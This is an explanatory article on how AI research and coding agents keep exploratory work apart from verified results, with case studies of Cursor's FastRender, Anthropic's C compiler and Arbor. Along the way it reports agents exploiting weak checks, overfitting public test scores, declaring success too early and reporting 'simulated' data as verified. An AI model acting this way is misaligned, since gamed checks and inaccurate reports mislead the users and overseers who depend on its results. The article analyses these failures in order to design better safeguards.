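# Keeping exploratory work apart from verified results in AI research and coding agents

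## The parts of the design and why they are kept apart

AI agents that do research or write software are language models running in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out (edits a file, trains a small network, searches a library), and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. A run can last days and produce thousands of ideas, most of them wrong. Several systems from 2026 therefore give the agents one place to try anything and a separate place for work that has passed a check.

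Suppose an agent is improving a program that sorts customer messages into categories. It tries twenty changes, scoring each one on the same fifty messages, and three raise the score. It then scores those three on several hundred messages it has not used before. Only one still helps; the other two happened to suit the first fifty. The *exploratory workspace* is the working copy in which the agent tried all twenty changes, along with its notes and failures. The *verified record* is the version that users receive, which includes the one good change. The *gate* between them is the second round of scoring. The agent also learns from the gate which two changes failed and by how much, and this *feedback* helps it choose the next twenty.

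In real runs, too, only a small share of attempts succeed, though the numbers are larger. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model, and it found 20 improvements in 700 experiments. In *AutoResearch* (2026), a system produced about 2,584 ideas in a week, of which 355 survived review by several models, 22 reached an experiment and 14 held up. The last step removed the smallest share of ideas, and hundreds were still waiting in the queue, so the figures reflect scarce computing time as well as bad ideas.

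*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system in which all four parts are easy to see. Its agents post proposals to a forum, where other agents criticise them before anyone uses computing time to test them. All the agents build on the current best program, the "champion". If a change beats the champion by no more than the normal variation between training runs, it must beat the champion again with a second random seed (a different random starting point) before replacing it. A registry lists failed directions, with the change in performance and the reason for rejection. On a language-model training task, the team of agents needed 34 experiments to reach a level of performance that a single agent reached in 65, but the two setups differ in too many ways to credit the gate for new champions alone.

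### Without a gate

If the agent in the example had kept every change that raised its first score, it would have kept two useless changes along with the good one. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how often this happens. They let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, keep whatever scored better on a small test set, and start again from there. They also scored every rewrite on 600 items kept out of the loop. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting.

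A test set of *n* items can only detect differences of about √(*v*/*n*) or more, where *v* is the per-item variance of the difference between two versions. If *v* is 0.1, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed, that threshold is 8 percentage points for 16 items and 2 points for 256. A loop that picks the best of several noisy scores will tend to pick one that is too high. In Hu and Tang's main study, the final score overstated the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

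A version kept because of a lucky score then distorts later comparisons. Suppose the loop kept a version that scored five points too high by chance. A later change that really adds three points will look like a loss of two, unless it has the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but say they could not isolate how much harm it does.

Other errors spread through what agents write down. An agent writes "probably caused by the cache" in its notes, and a second agent summarises the notes and drops the "probably". The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes this loss of hedging in agent memory and argues that a remembered finding is a claim that somebody should check before acting on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced such errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run,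 and in 74 runs the agents kept and reused it. In 68 runs the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven of them. In one case a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A language model annotated the runs, and no human has checked the annotations yet. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often a reused guess does no harm.

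Reuse matters because the steps of a long task depend on one another. If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never repaired, then all *t* steps are right with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. For thirty steps, this is 0.55 when *p* is 0.98 and 0.97 when *p* is 0.999. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the number of steps at which the probability of success falls to *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. It falls to one half after about 34 steps when *p* is 0.98 and about 690 when *p* is 0.999.

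A gate can supply most of that difference. If it catches 19 of every 20 faulty steps and the agent redoes them, the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.1%, which raises the success rate per step from 0.98 to 0.999. This assumes that the gate passes all sound work and does not overlook the same faults as the agent. Over very long chains, even 0.999 is far too low. At 0.999999 per step, the probability that a million steps all succeed is 0.37. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an approach that cuts the task into the smallest possible pieces so that an agent can focus on one at a time.

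The formula predicts success rates poorly, and its estimates can be too high or too low. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple running sum to keep and planted errors in the conversation history. The models then made more errors of their own, so the error rate rises as errors accumulate. This effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering. In contrast, *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 72.7% of chains of twenty linked tasks, when independent errors would have given a 35% success rate. Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final answer and some of the earlier steps.

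### When every idea must be right at once

Letting agents write down only what they can already defend would lose ideas that are wrong as they stand but good after repair. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions. The mathematicians wanted small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite geometry such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The system's first attempt in three dimensions was not optimal, and it used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added a probabilistic idea, and improved on the best known bound.

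The way a search scores unfinished work matters for the same reason. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, the natural score is the number of touching cylinders, with minus infinity for any illegal arrangement. Georgiev and colleagues got better results with a score based on distances, which gives credit for coming close. They also found that runs using only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than runs that included some cheaper ones. They guess that the weaker models add variety, though their ideas are worse on average. *Nomad* (2026) instructs its exploring agent to revise a hypothesis when the evidence contradicts it and to refine it when the evidence supports a more precise version.

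A gate can therefore admit faulty work (*false acceptance*) or reject sound work (*false rejection*). In the message-sorting example, a gate that reused the original fifty messages would have falsely accepted two changes, while one that demanded a ten-point gain might have falsely rejected the good one. In general, a stricter gate makes fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. Rejecting a half-right idea is not an error, because the idea is faulty, and its useful part is lost only if the agent deletes it. A separate workspace lets the agent keep the idea, improve it and resubmit it later.

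For that to work, the system also has to keep the reasons for failure. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs in which language models improved programs by repeated mutation, and found that about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Some of this may be useful backtracking, but much of it looks like forgetting, which a registry of dead ends addresses. In *Epi* (2026), the agent develops alternatives on separate branches and keeps a long-term memory of the approaches it abandoned and why. *AutoResearch* does not yet feed confirmed and refuted results back into the search, but lists this as a next step.

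### Kinds of gate

Six kinds of check can serve as the gate, alone or in combination:

- Software tests run the changed program on cases with known answers and block the change if any answer is wrong.
- A held-out score measures a change on data that the agents could not use to guide their search.
- A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules.
- Reviewer agents are language models with the task of finding faults in another agent's work.
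- A provenance check demands a recorded link from each claim to the run, file or source that supports it.
- Human judgment covers what the other five cannot, such as whether a result is interesting or answers the right question.

Each automated check has its own weak spots, and a long enough search tends to find them. AlphaEvolve exploited checks that tested a condition such as positivity only at sample points, when it should have held everywhere. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from competitive programming tasks on private tests and found that two of the four search frameworks had overfitted the public score on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a program gained on the public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private one.

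The usual safeguard is a held-out score, which takes some care to set up. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much a result varies when only the random seed changes. It then reruns the best few candidates on fresh seeds and credits a gain only if it exceeds that variation by a set margin. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest versions on 64 unused items removed, on average, the exaggeration in a loop's reported gain. However, none of the stricter acceptance rules they tried led to better final versions than simply keeping whatever scored higher. Their results suggest that a good acceptance check makes reports of progress more accurate, but leave open whether it makes progress faster.

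For errors that spread as text, Wang and colleagues judged which controls would have addressed each of the 95 failures they studied. They concluded that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence would have addressed 74% of them. A provenance rule was most often the most direct remedy, mainly because it would have stopped agents from storing invented facts. They made these judgments after the fact, and nobody has rerun the agents with the controls in place.

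A design can also use several gates in sequence. For a related problem in finite geometry, AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof, and a third translated the proof into Lean. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for the third system to translate, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

### Where the design comes from

Long before AI agents existed, programmers used version control to keep half-finished changes in private copies or branches of the code, where they disturbed nobody, while the team shared one main branch. Kent Beck developed continuous integration in the 1990s. As Fowler (2024) describes it in *Continuous Integration*, everyone merges into the main branch at least once a day, and an automated build tests every merge. Agile Alliance dates continuous integration's place among the core practices of Extreme Programming,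 Beck's software development method, to 1998. In *Not Rocket Science Rule*, the programmer Graydon Hoare states the idea as a rule to "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". In the system he recalls, programmers could freely put sloppy work into one repository, and an automated process kept it out of the other if it broke a test. But Fowler wants work to stay apart only for hours, because two changes that each work alone can break when combined, and the repair gets harder the longer they stay apart. He also thinks that for a close-knit team, the delay from human review before every merge often outweighs the benefit.

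The step from programmers to language models came with FunSearch, built at Google DeepMind and described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). A person supplies a function that scores solutions. The system shows a language model two of the better programs found so far, the model writes a new one, and an evaluator runs it. The system discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output. It stores the rest, including weak ones, with their scores in a database used for later prompts. After about a million samples, FunSearch had found, among other things, a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line, larger than any known before. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It evolves whole files of code rather than a single function, and needs thousands of samples rather than millions.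 *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reported that, on more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026), under the same title, described it as a regular tool in the design of the company's AI chips. In both systems, the same score guides the search and selects the winner. This is safe when a computer can check exactly whether three points lie on a line, but much less safe when the score is a noisy measurement on fifty messages.

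## Cursor's browser project, where errors were tolerated until a final clean-up

An easy way to check changes to ordinary code is to accept only those that compile and pass the tests. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, decided not to enforce this check on every change when it ran hundreds of coding agents for a week to build a web browser, FastRender. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the shared code) an hour. The agents made 10 million tool calls, such as editing a file or running a command, and nobody intervened once they had started.

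In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the programmer Simon Willison's January 2026 interview with him, Lin says the number of agents peaked at about 2,000, with around 300 on each machine, and recalls "thousands" of commits an hour. Even if all of the repository's nearly 30,000 commits came from that one week, the average was only about 180 an hour, so that rate cannot have lasted long.

### From a shared file to a tree of planners

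Lin began by telling a single agent to plan a browser engine and then keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but lost track of the whole project and often announced success far too early. He then split the plan among several agents, which produced more but had no way to share what they had found.

His next design gave all agents equal roles and one shared file, in which each agent recorded what it was working on. An agent had to lock the file before editing it, so that two agents couldn't edit it at once. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three because most were waiting. Lin also tried a version without locks, in which an edit failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. His earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, calls this version simpler and more robust,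 but all the agents still chose small, safe changes because none was responsible for the hard parts.

Lin then gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote out the whole approach, an executor carried it out by giving tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end whether the system needed another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round took as long as its slowest worker. When agents discovered something the plan didn't cover, they could not change course until the next round.

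To remove the rounds, Lin dropped the judge and let the executor plan as it went along. The executor had to explore the code, plan, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the work was finished. It paused at random, stopped agents that were still running, did the coding itself and declared the project complete too early. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many jobs at once.

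The final design separates those jobs again. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can pass part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide it further in the same way. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the repository and has no contact with other workers.

When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a written handoff covering what it did, its findings, its concerns and any departures from the task. For example, a worker asked to lay out tables might report that the function for measuring text returns the wrong widths, and the planner can then create a task to fix it. Reports of faults therefore reach an agent with a wider view, without hundreds of workers having to read one another's messages. But a handoff is only the worker's own account, so a planner that relies on it can inherit the worker's mistakes.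 The agents also had more objective feedback from the compiler and from comparing screenshots of rendered pages with reference images.

An early version also had a central gate, an agent called the integrator that checked quality across the whole project and merged the workers' changes. The single integrator quickly became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Lin tried to fix this with new prompts, then removed the role and let workers merge their own changes, which made the shared branch part of the exploratory workspace. *Arbor*, by contrast, puts a held-out test between an agent's working copy and the shared version, and in the textbook project that follows it, a proof checker controls what enters the main library.

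### Why full correctness stalled the system

Lin at first required the code to be fully correct before every commit. A single typo or changed function could then halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and many worked on the same one at once and got in each other's way.

Suppose 100 workers share a file with a function that measures text. One worker adds a required argument and updates every existing call. Another, using a slightly older copy, writes a new call without the argument. Each change compiles alone, but the two don't compile together. Under a strict rule that the code must compile before anyone can commit, everyone has to wait until one worker repairs the call. A six-minute repair would then take almost ten hours from the other 99 workers combined. Without the rule, they could keep working during the repair.

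The loss grows with the number of workers, because more workers also cause more faults. Let *N* workers each finish *c* commits an hour, let a fraction *q* of commits break the shared code, and let each break stop everybody for *r* hours. Each hour of normal running then produces *Ncq* breaks and *Ncqr* hours of standstill, so the output per hour is

*Nc* / (1 + *Ncqr*).

Take two commits an hour per worker, a 2% chance of a break and six minutes per repair:

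| Workers | Commits an hour with no stoppages | Commits an hour under the strict rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 40 | 37 |
| 300 | 600 | 273 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 444 |

Adding workers cannot raise the output above 1/(*qr*), which is 500 commits an hour here. The inputs are invented, and the formula does not account for blocked workers often being able to continue with their own tasks, which would raise output. It also keeps the repair time fixed, although Lin saw agents obstruct each other's repairs, which would lower output.

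Cursor therefore let workers commit code with small errors and left them for whichever agent found them to fix. Lin reports that the number of errors stayed small and constant, and that agents usually fixed them within a few commits. He doesn't give a measured error rate or compare finished work under the two rules.

Code can also have a constant error rate and almost never work. At 1,000 commits an hour, each with a 2% chance of breaking the code, there are 20 breaks an hour on average. If each break lasts six minutes, an average of two are unfixed at any moment. If breaks occur at random, the code has none about 14% of the time (e<sup>−2</sup>). If each lasts 15 minutes, the average rises to five and the code has none less than 1% of the time. In both cases the number of errors is stable, but a person who downloads the latest version will probably get code that does not compile.

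As a lesson from the project, Lin proposes a separate "green" branch, named after the colour that marks a passing test. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the shared code, fix it in a quick pass and release the result. The green branch would be the verified record, and only the agent preparing the snapshot would have to wait for the code to be correct. Lin does not report having tried this.

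Tolerating errors also causes problems during the work, because agents cannot run a program's tests if it does not compile. To reduce this problem, Cursor's agents split the browser into many self-contained packages in a later run, so that a fault in one stops only the packages that depend on it. The code was badly broken during the reorganisation, but Lin reports that the agents got it close to working within a few days. They also worked several times faster than before, because they spent far less time waiting for the code to compile.

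### What outsiders found

Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026 and published the code. Two days later, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that compiling the code failed with 34 errors and that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Agents had also merged recent changes while automatic checks were failing. Some of those checks failed because they were misconfigured, so they are weaker evidence than the failed builds. Cursor had not marked any version as known to work, as a green branch would have done.

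By 19 January the repository had build instructions. Willison reports in a note also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that he followed them and got a working browser. Google's home page and his own site were legible and mostly correct, with some unstyled buttons and misplaced symbols. In the interview a few days later, Lin loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but somewhat slow. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while other agents were still working on it. The quick recovery suggests that the faults were shallow, as one would expect from Lin's account. But the recovery came after the announcement, and neither Willison nor Lin explains how much of the repair the agents did themselves.

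Code that runs can still be hard to change. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 2.1 out of 5 for architecture and 1.3 for maintainability, a score among the lowest 5% of the systems the company sees. The company estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in code rated four stars. It sells the tool that produced these scores, and it examined only the structure of the code, not how well the browser displays pages.

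The critic, embedding-shapes, also built a competing browser by directing a single agent for three days. According to Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), the result was 20,000 lines of code that can display web pages, compared with about 1.6 million lines in Cursor's FastRender. The two projects differ in scope, and a person steered the smaller one throughout, but the comparison still shows that the size of Cursor's code is a poor measure of progress.

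Lin came closest to a reply in his interview with Willison, where he said that Cursor never meant the browser to be usable software and wanted to study how large numbers of agents behave together. He repeated that the errors came at a stable rate and did not accumulate, and said that accepting them was a worthwhile trade for speed. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, had written that the browser "kind of works". In Goldman's article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026), the Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle says he would not replace Chrome with it.

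In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and reports a properly measured experiment that Cursor ran six months later. Cursor had the old system and a redesigned one rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone, then scored both on a held-out test. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet and, as the news site The Decoder reported, did not know that the test suite existed. After four hours, the new system passed between 73 and 85% of the tests, depending on the language models used, and beat the old one in every configuration. With the model Grok 4.5 it reached 80%, while Cursor had to pause the old system before its second hour.

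The new system kept the high speed and improved coordination by using its own version control software, which handles up to about 1,000 commits a second and makes collisions between agents visible early. But Cursor changed several things at once, so the scores don't measure how much any rule about errors contributed.

### Stricter tests for a C compiler

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction on a smaller project. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

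Carlini's agents, like Cursor's workers, each had their own copy of the code and merged their changes into a shared version. They used locks too, but with a separate small file for each task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software rejected one claim, and that agent picked another task. Agents did not have to wait for a single file, so the locks did not cause the delays that Lin saw.

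Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration and stricter enforcement, so that new commits could not break working code. Such a rule slows 16 agents only a little. In the example above, they would still deliver 30 of their 32 commits an hour. Compilers also have large collections of existing tests, so the automated checks could cover a great deal without human help.

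Carlini gives no figures from before and after the change. Even with the stricter gate, new features and repairs still often broke old ones when he tried to fix the compiler's remaining weaknesses. A gate can keep a faulty change out of the shared code, but the agent still has to find a change that works.

Carlini's agents also all worked on the same fault, as Cursor's had, but for a different reason. Compiling the Linux kernel is one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Cursor had relaxed its check to keep its agents from converging on one fault, but Carlini made his more precise by using GCC, an established compiler he could trust. His test compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the fault was not in the files from the new compiler. If it failed,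 the test could switch more files back to GCC to narrow down the location. The agents could then work on different bugs.

The compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but Carlini does not consider it a replacement for an established one. It fails on some projects, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC with all optimisation turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes him as saying that it resembles a "competent textbook implementation". Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

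### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Before accepting a change, the maintainer of an open-source project usually checks more than whether the tests pass. The change should also reuse the project's existing functions, follow its conventions, and include tests that would catch a real bug. Cursor's browser fell short of standards like these in ways no compiler could have reported. Lin had wanted the browser built from scratch, but the agents used an existing library, Taffy, for page layout. One agent also added a ready-made JavaScript engine because it needed one before the other agents had finished theirs. Lin blames his instructions, which had not said which libraries were allowed.

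Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure whether an agent's work meets the maintainer's standard. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task turning problems from their own projects into tests for AI models. The prompts are deliberately informal, so a model has to infer part of what the maintainer wants. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one place when related code has the same bug. A model that fixes only the place described can pass the obvious test and still leave users with the bug elsewhere.

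A solution that violates any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted sum of the remaining criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, explains that the grading combines held-out tests with a list of requirements written by maintainers, including style and the safety of existing features. For the original version, Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a rate of false positives (called false acceptances here) 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an older coding benchmark that relies on tests.

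Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria, and every model that Cognition compared on both versions scored lower on the new one:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
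| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led Cognition's comparison in October 2026 with a score of 45.5%. The score is a weighted total, not the share of solutions that maintainers would merge. The models get no comments from a maintainer, whereas a contributor to a real project can usually revise a rejected change and resubmit it.

Given these results, if the fix-up pass on the green branch only gets the code to compile and pass its tests, it will release work that a maintainer would have sent back. Human review misses faults too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, often because the audit had found subtle problems in the original. In one case, an auditing agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

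## Arbor, which searches on one test and accepts on another

Arbor keeps each change in a separate copy of the code until that change beats the current best version on a held-out test. Cursor, by contrast, let its agents merge broken code and left the repairs for later. Arbor was built in June 2026 at Renmin University of China and Microsoft Research, and *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

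The user supplies a starting program, a goal and two tests that measure the same thing on different data. Agents may run the development test any number of times while looking for improvements. Arbor runs the held-out test to decide whether a promising change becomes part of the current best version. With a web-search agent, for example, the development test had 50 questions and the held-out test had 300 others.

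### The hypothesis tree

Arbor records its exploratory work in a tree whose root represents the starting program. The nodes below the root are broad directions, such as "check answers more carefully", and each branches into specific changes that an agent can build and test.

Each node holds a hypothesis about how a change would improve the program. After a test, the node also holds the development score, a factual account of what happened, a lesson for later experiments (the *insight*) and the name of the branch with the code. A status field marks the node as pending, running, done, merged or pruned. A pruned node stays in the tree with the reason for its failure. Because the facts and the lesson have separate fields, an agent can check the lesson against what was observed.

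One long-lived agent, the coordinator, manages the tree but may not edit the program. It repeats six steps:

1. **Observe.** The coordinator reads the tree, because Arbor shortens the agent's conversation history when it gets too long.
2. **Ideate.** It picks a node and proposes more specific hypotheses beneath it, using the lessons from earlier successes and failures.
3. **Select.** It chooses which hypotheses to test next. A test can be worthwhile even if the idea will probably fail, because the failure may settle a question.
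4. **Dispatch.** It gives each chosen hypothesis to an executor, a short-lived agent that builds the change and runs the development test. Up to four executors work at once.
5. **Backpropagate.** It writes the results into the tested nodes. A language model then summarises the lessons at each level up to the root, in fewer than 200 words per node.
6. **Decide.** It continues a direction, prunes it, ends the run or sends the best new candidate to the gate.

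A candidate must first beat the current best version on the development test by a set margin. Arbor then runs the held-out test in a fresh copy of the code and merges the candidate only if it scores strictly higher than the current best. Jin and colleagues give 5% as the default margin, but it cannot have applied to every task, because on one task Arbor merged two changes with a combined development gain of 3%.

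### One executor, one hypothesis

Each executor, like Cursor's workers, has its own copy of the repository, called a *worktree*. It may fix its own bugs and choose the technical details, but it may not replace the hypothesis, even if the score does not rise.

Suppose an executor has to test whether a search agent gives better answers when it checks them against every condition in the question. The check doesn't help, so the executor runs the search five times and takes the most common answer, which raises accuracy by six points. If it reported that score, the coordinator would record that checking conditions works, pass the lesson up the tree and plan more experiments based on that false conclusion. Under Arbor's rule, the executor reports that checking didn't help. The coordinator can then propose repeated searches as a separate hypothesis.

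Some of the barriers around executors are weaker than this rule suggests. Executors have instructions never to run the held-out test, but Arbor puts the test's command and scores in their prompts, and they can run shell commands. Their worktrees also share one version-control database. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one agent read another's unfinished solution through such a database, and recommends a fresh copy without shared history for every run. Jin and colleagues report no such leak in Arbor.

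### Results on six tasks

Jin and colleagues compared Arbor with two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on six tasks. Each system had up to 48 hours per run. Arbor and Claude Code used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6, while Codex used GPT-5.5. Arbor consumed 20 to 43 million tokens per task, on a similar scale to the other two. It had the best held-out score on all six:

| Task | What the score measures | Start | Codex | Claude Code | Arbor |
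| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimiser design | Training steps needed (lower is better) | 3,325 | 3,325 | 3,287.5 | 3,237.5 |
| Architecture design | Final loss (lower is better) | 1.098 | 1.083 | 1.033 | 1.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks solved, % | 69.81 | 73.59 | 71.70 | 77.36 |
| BrowseComp | Questions answered correctly, % | 45.33 | 50.00 | 53.33 | 67.67 |
| Writing search questions | Questions of useful difficulty, % | 5.00 | 9.00 | 12.00 | 18.00 |
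| Writing maths problems | Problems of useful difficulty, % | 1.04 | 6.25 | 8.33 | 20.83 |

In the last two tasks, the agents improve a program that writes questions. A question counts as usefully difficult if a fixed AI solver fails on its first attempt but succeeds within four.

Jin and colleagues report that Arbor's average relative gain was more than 2.5 times that of either competitor. In the table, Arbor's relative gains average 2.6 times Claude Code's, but the maths task accounts for 85% of Arbor's total because the starting score on that task was so low (one problem in 96). Without that task, the ratio is about 2.

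The held-out test is also stronger for some tasks than others. For the two model-training tasks (optimiser and architecture design), it repeats the training with new random seeds but measures the loss on the same validation data. It can therefore detect a result that depended on a lucky seed, but not a program that overfits that data.

### Terminal-Bench, where the two tests disagree

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a terminal. The systems had to improve the benchmark's official agent by changing its prompts and control code, while the language model inside it stayed the same. Jin and colleagues set aside 36 tasks for development and 53 for the held-out test:

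| Version | Solved in development (of 36) | Solved in the held-out test (of 53) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 21 (58.33%) | 37 (69.81%) |
| Codex | 23 (63.89%) | 39 (73.59%) |
| Claude Code | 27 (75.00%) | 38 (71.70%) |
| Arbor | 26 (72.22%) | 41 (77.36%) |

Someone choosing by development score would have picked Claude Code's version. Its score fell only from 75.00 in development to 71.70 on the held-out tasks, but it lost more of its gain than that drop suggests, because the held-out tasks were easier and the starting agent scored 11 points higher on them. Claude Code's changes gained six tasks in development but only one in the held-out test, while Arbor's gained five in development and four in the held-out test. This would be expected if Claude Code had fitted its changes to the development tasks, but the two systems differ by only three held-out tasks.

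### From 249 nodes to 25 merges

Few of Arbor's ideas reached the current best version:

| | All six tasks | Architecture design | Other five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes in the tree | 249 | 150 | 99 |
| Better than the starting program in development | 61 | 15 | 46 |
| Merged | 25 | 9 | 16 |

The architecture design task has the largest effect on the totals. Only one in ten of its nodes beat the starting program, compared with almost half in the other tasks. The total of 249 may also include broad directions that no executor tested directly.

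Jin and colleagues do not report how many candidates reached the held-out test and failed it. The fall from 61 to 25 doesn't show this, because an idea can beat the starting program and still be worse than the current best version, which has improved in the meantime.

### How failed ideas shaped the BrowseComp design

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Arbor began with a simple agent that searches, reads pages and answers. Arbor first hypothesized that the agent gives answers that fit the obvious clues in a question but violate a subtler condition. It tried two remedies, checking each condition separately and looking for contradictions, and both raised the development score.

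The results also showed that a checker could reject a wrong answer but rarely found the right one if the search had not turned it up. Part of the gain from looking for contradictions came just from writing answers in a more uniform format. The coordinator therefore moved from stricter checking to wider searching.

The next design ran several independent searches and collected the evidence for each candidate answer in a dossier. It then chose the answer whose dossier covered the most conditions, even if only a minority of the searches had found it. Three attempts to improve this design failed:

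- Searchers with different personas still found the same material and only ranked it differently.
- A judge that could run its own searches did well on the development questions but overfitted them.
- When all searchers broke the question into the same parts, their searches became too similar.

In the final design, the searchers share candidate answers and evidence in a second round, but never their plans. Ten of the 26 nodes in this tree beat the starting program in development, and Arbor merged three.

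On the 300 held-out questions, the final agent answered 67 more correctly than the starting agent. It also improved on two benchmarks that Arbor did not use in its search, rising from 25.5% to 31.5% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 61% to 69% on DeepSearchQA, though the error margins on DeepSearchQA overlap. These results are good evidence that the agent improved, but the final agent also runs several searches where the original ran one, and Jin and colleagues do not compare it with the original agent given the same number of attempts.

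Comparing a search with simpler methods on the same budget can change the conclusion about whether the search helps. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic improvement of an agent's control code on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With matched budgets, it did no better than simple methods that use the extra computation to solve the tasks themselves, and the improvements carried over poorly to held-out tasks. It did help on ARC-AGI-3 and a set of games when the search tailored the code to each task.

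### What the ablations leave out

Jin and colleagues removed two parts of Arbor in turn to find out which parts matter, testing each version on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions that award medals. The full system won medals in 18 competitions (81.82%). It won medals in 14 (63.64%) when a flat list of experiments replaced the tree, and in 12 (54.54%) when it kept the tree but passed no lessons up it.

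Both parts therefore seem to help, and the tree helps little without the lessons. But the differences are only four and six competitions, so their size is uncertain. Every version produced valid entries in all competitions, so removing a part affected the quality of the solutions but not whether they ran.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a version of Arbor without the held-out gate. Measuring the gate's effect would require a second run of Arbor that merges on development scores alone, with both final programs then scored on data that neither run had used.

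### Choosing winners by the held-out score

The final score can be too high because Arbor reports it on the same held-out tasks that it used to choose the winner. The effect matters most for Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest held-out tasks of the benchmarks with a pass rate. For an agent that solves three quarters of such tasks, the standard error of a score on 53 of them is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 53) ≈ 0.059, or about 6 points.

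Seven nodes beat the starting agent in development and Arbor merged three, so the gate presumably tested between three and seven candidates. If they were all equally good and each was tested on its own set of 53 tasks, the highest score would on average exceed their true score by about 5 points with three candidates and about 8 with seven.

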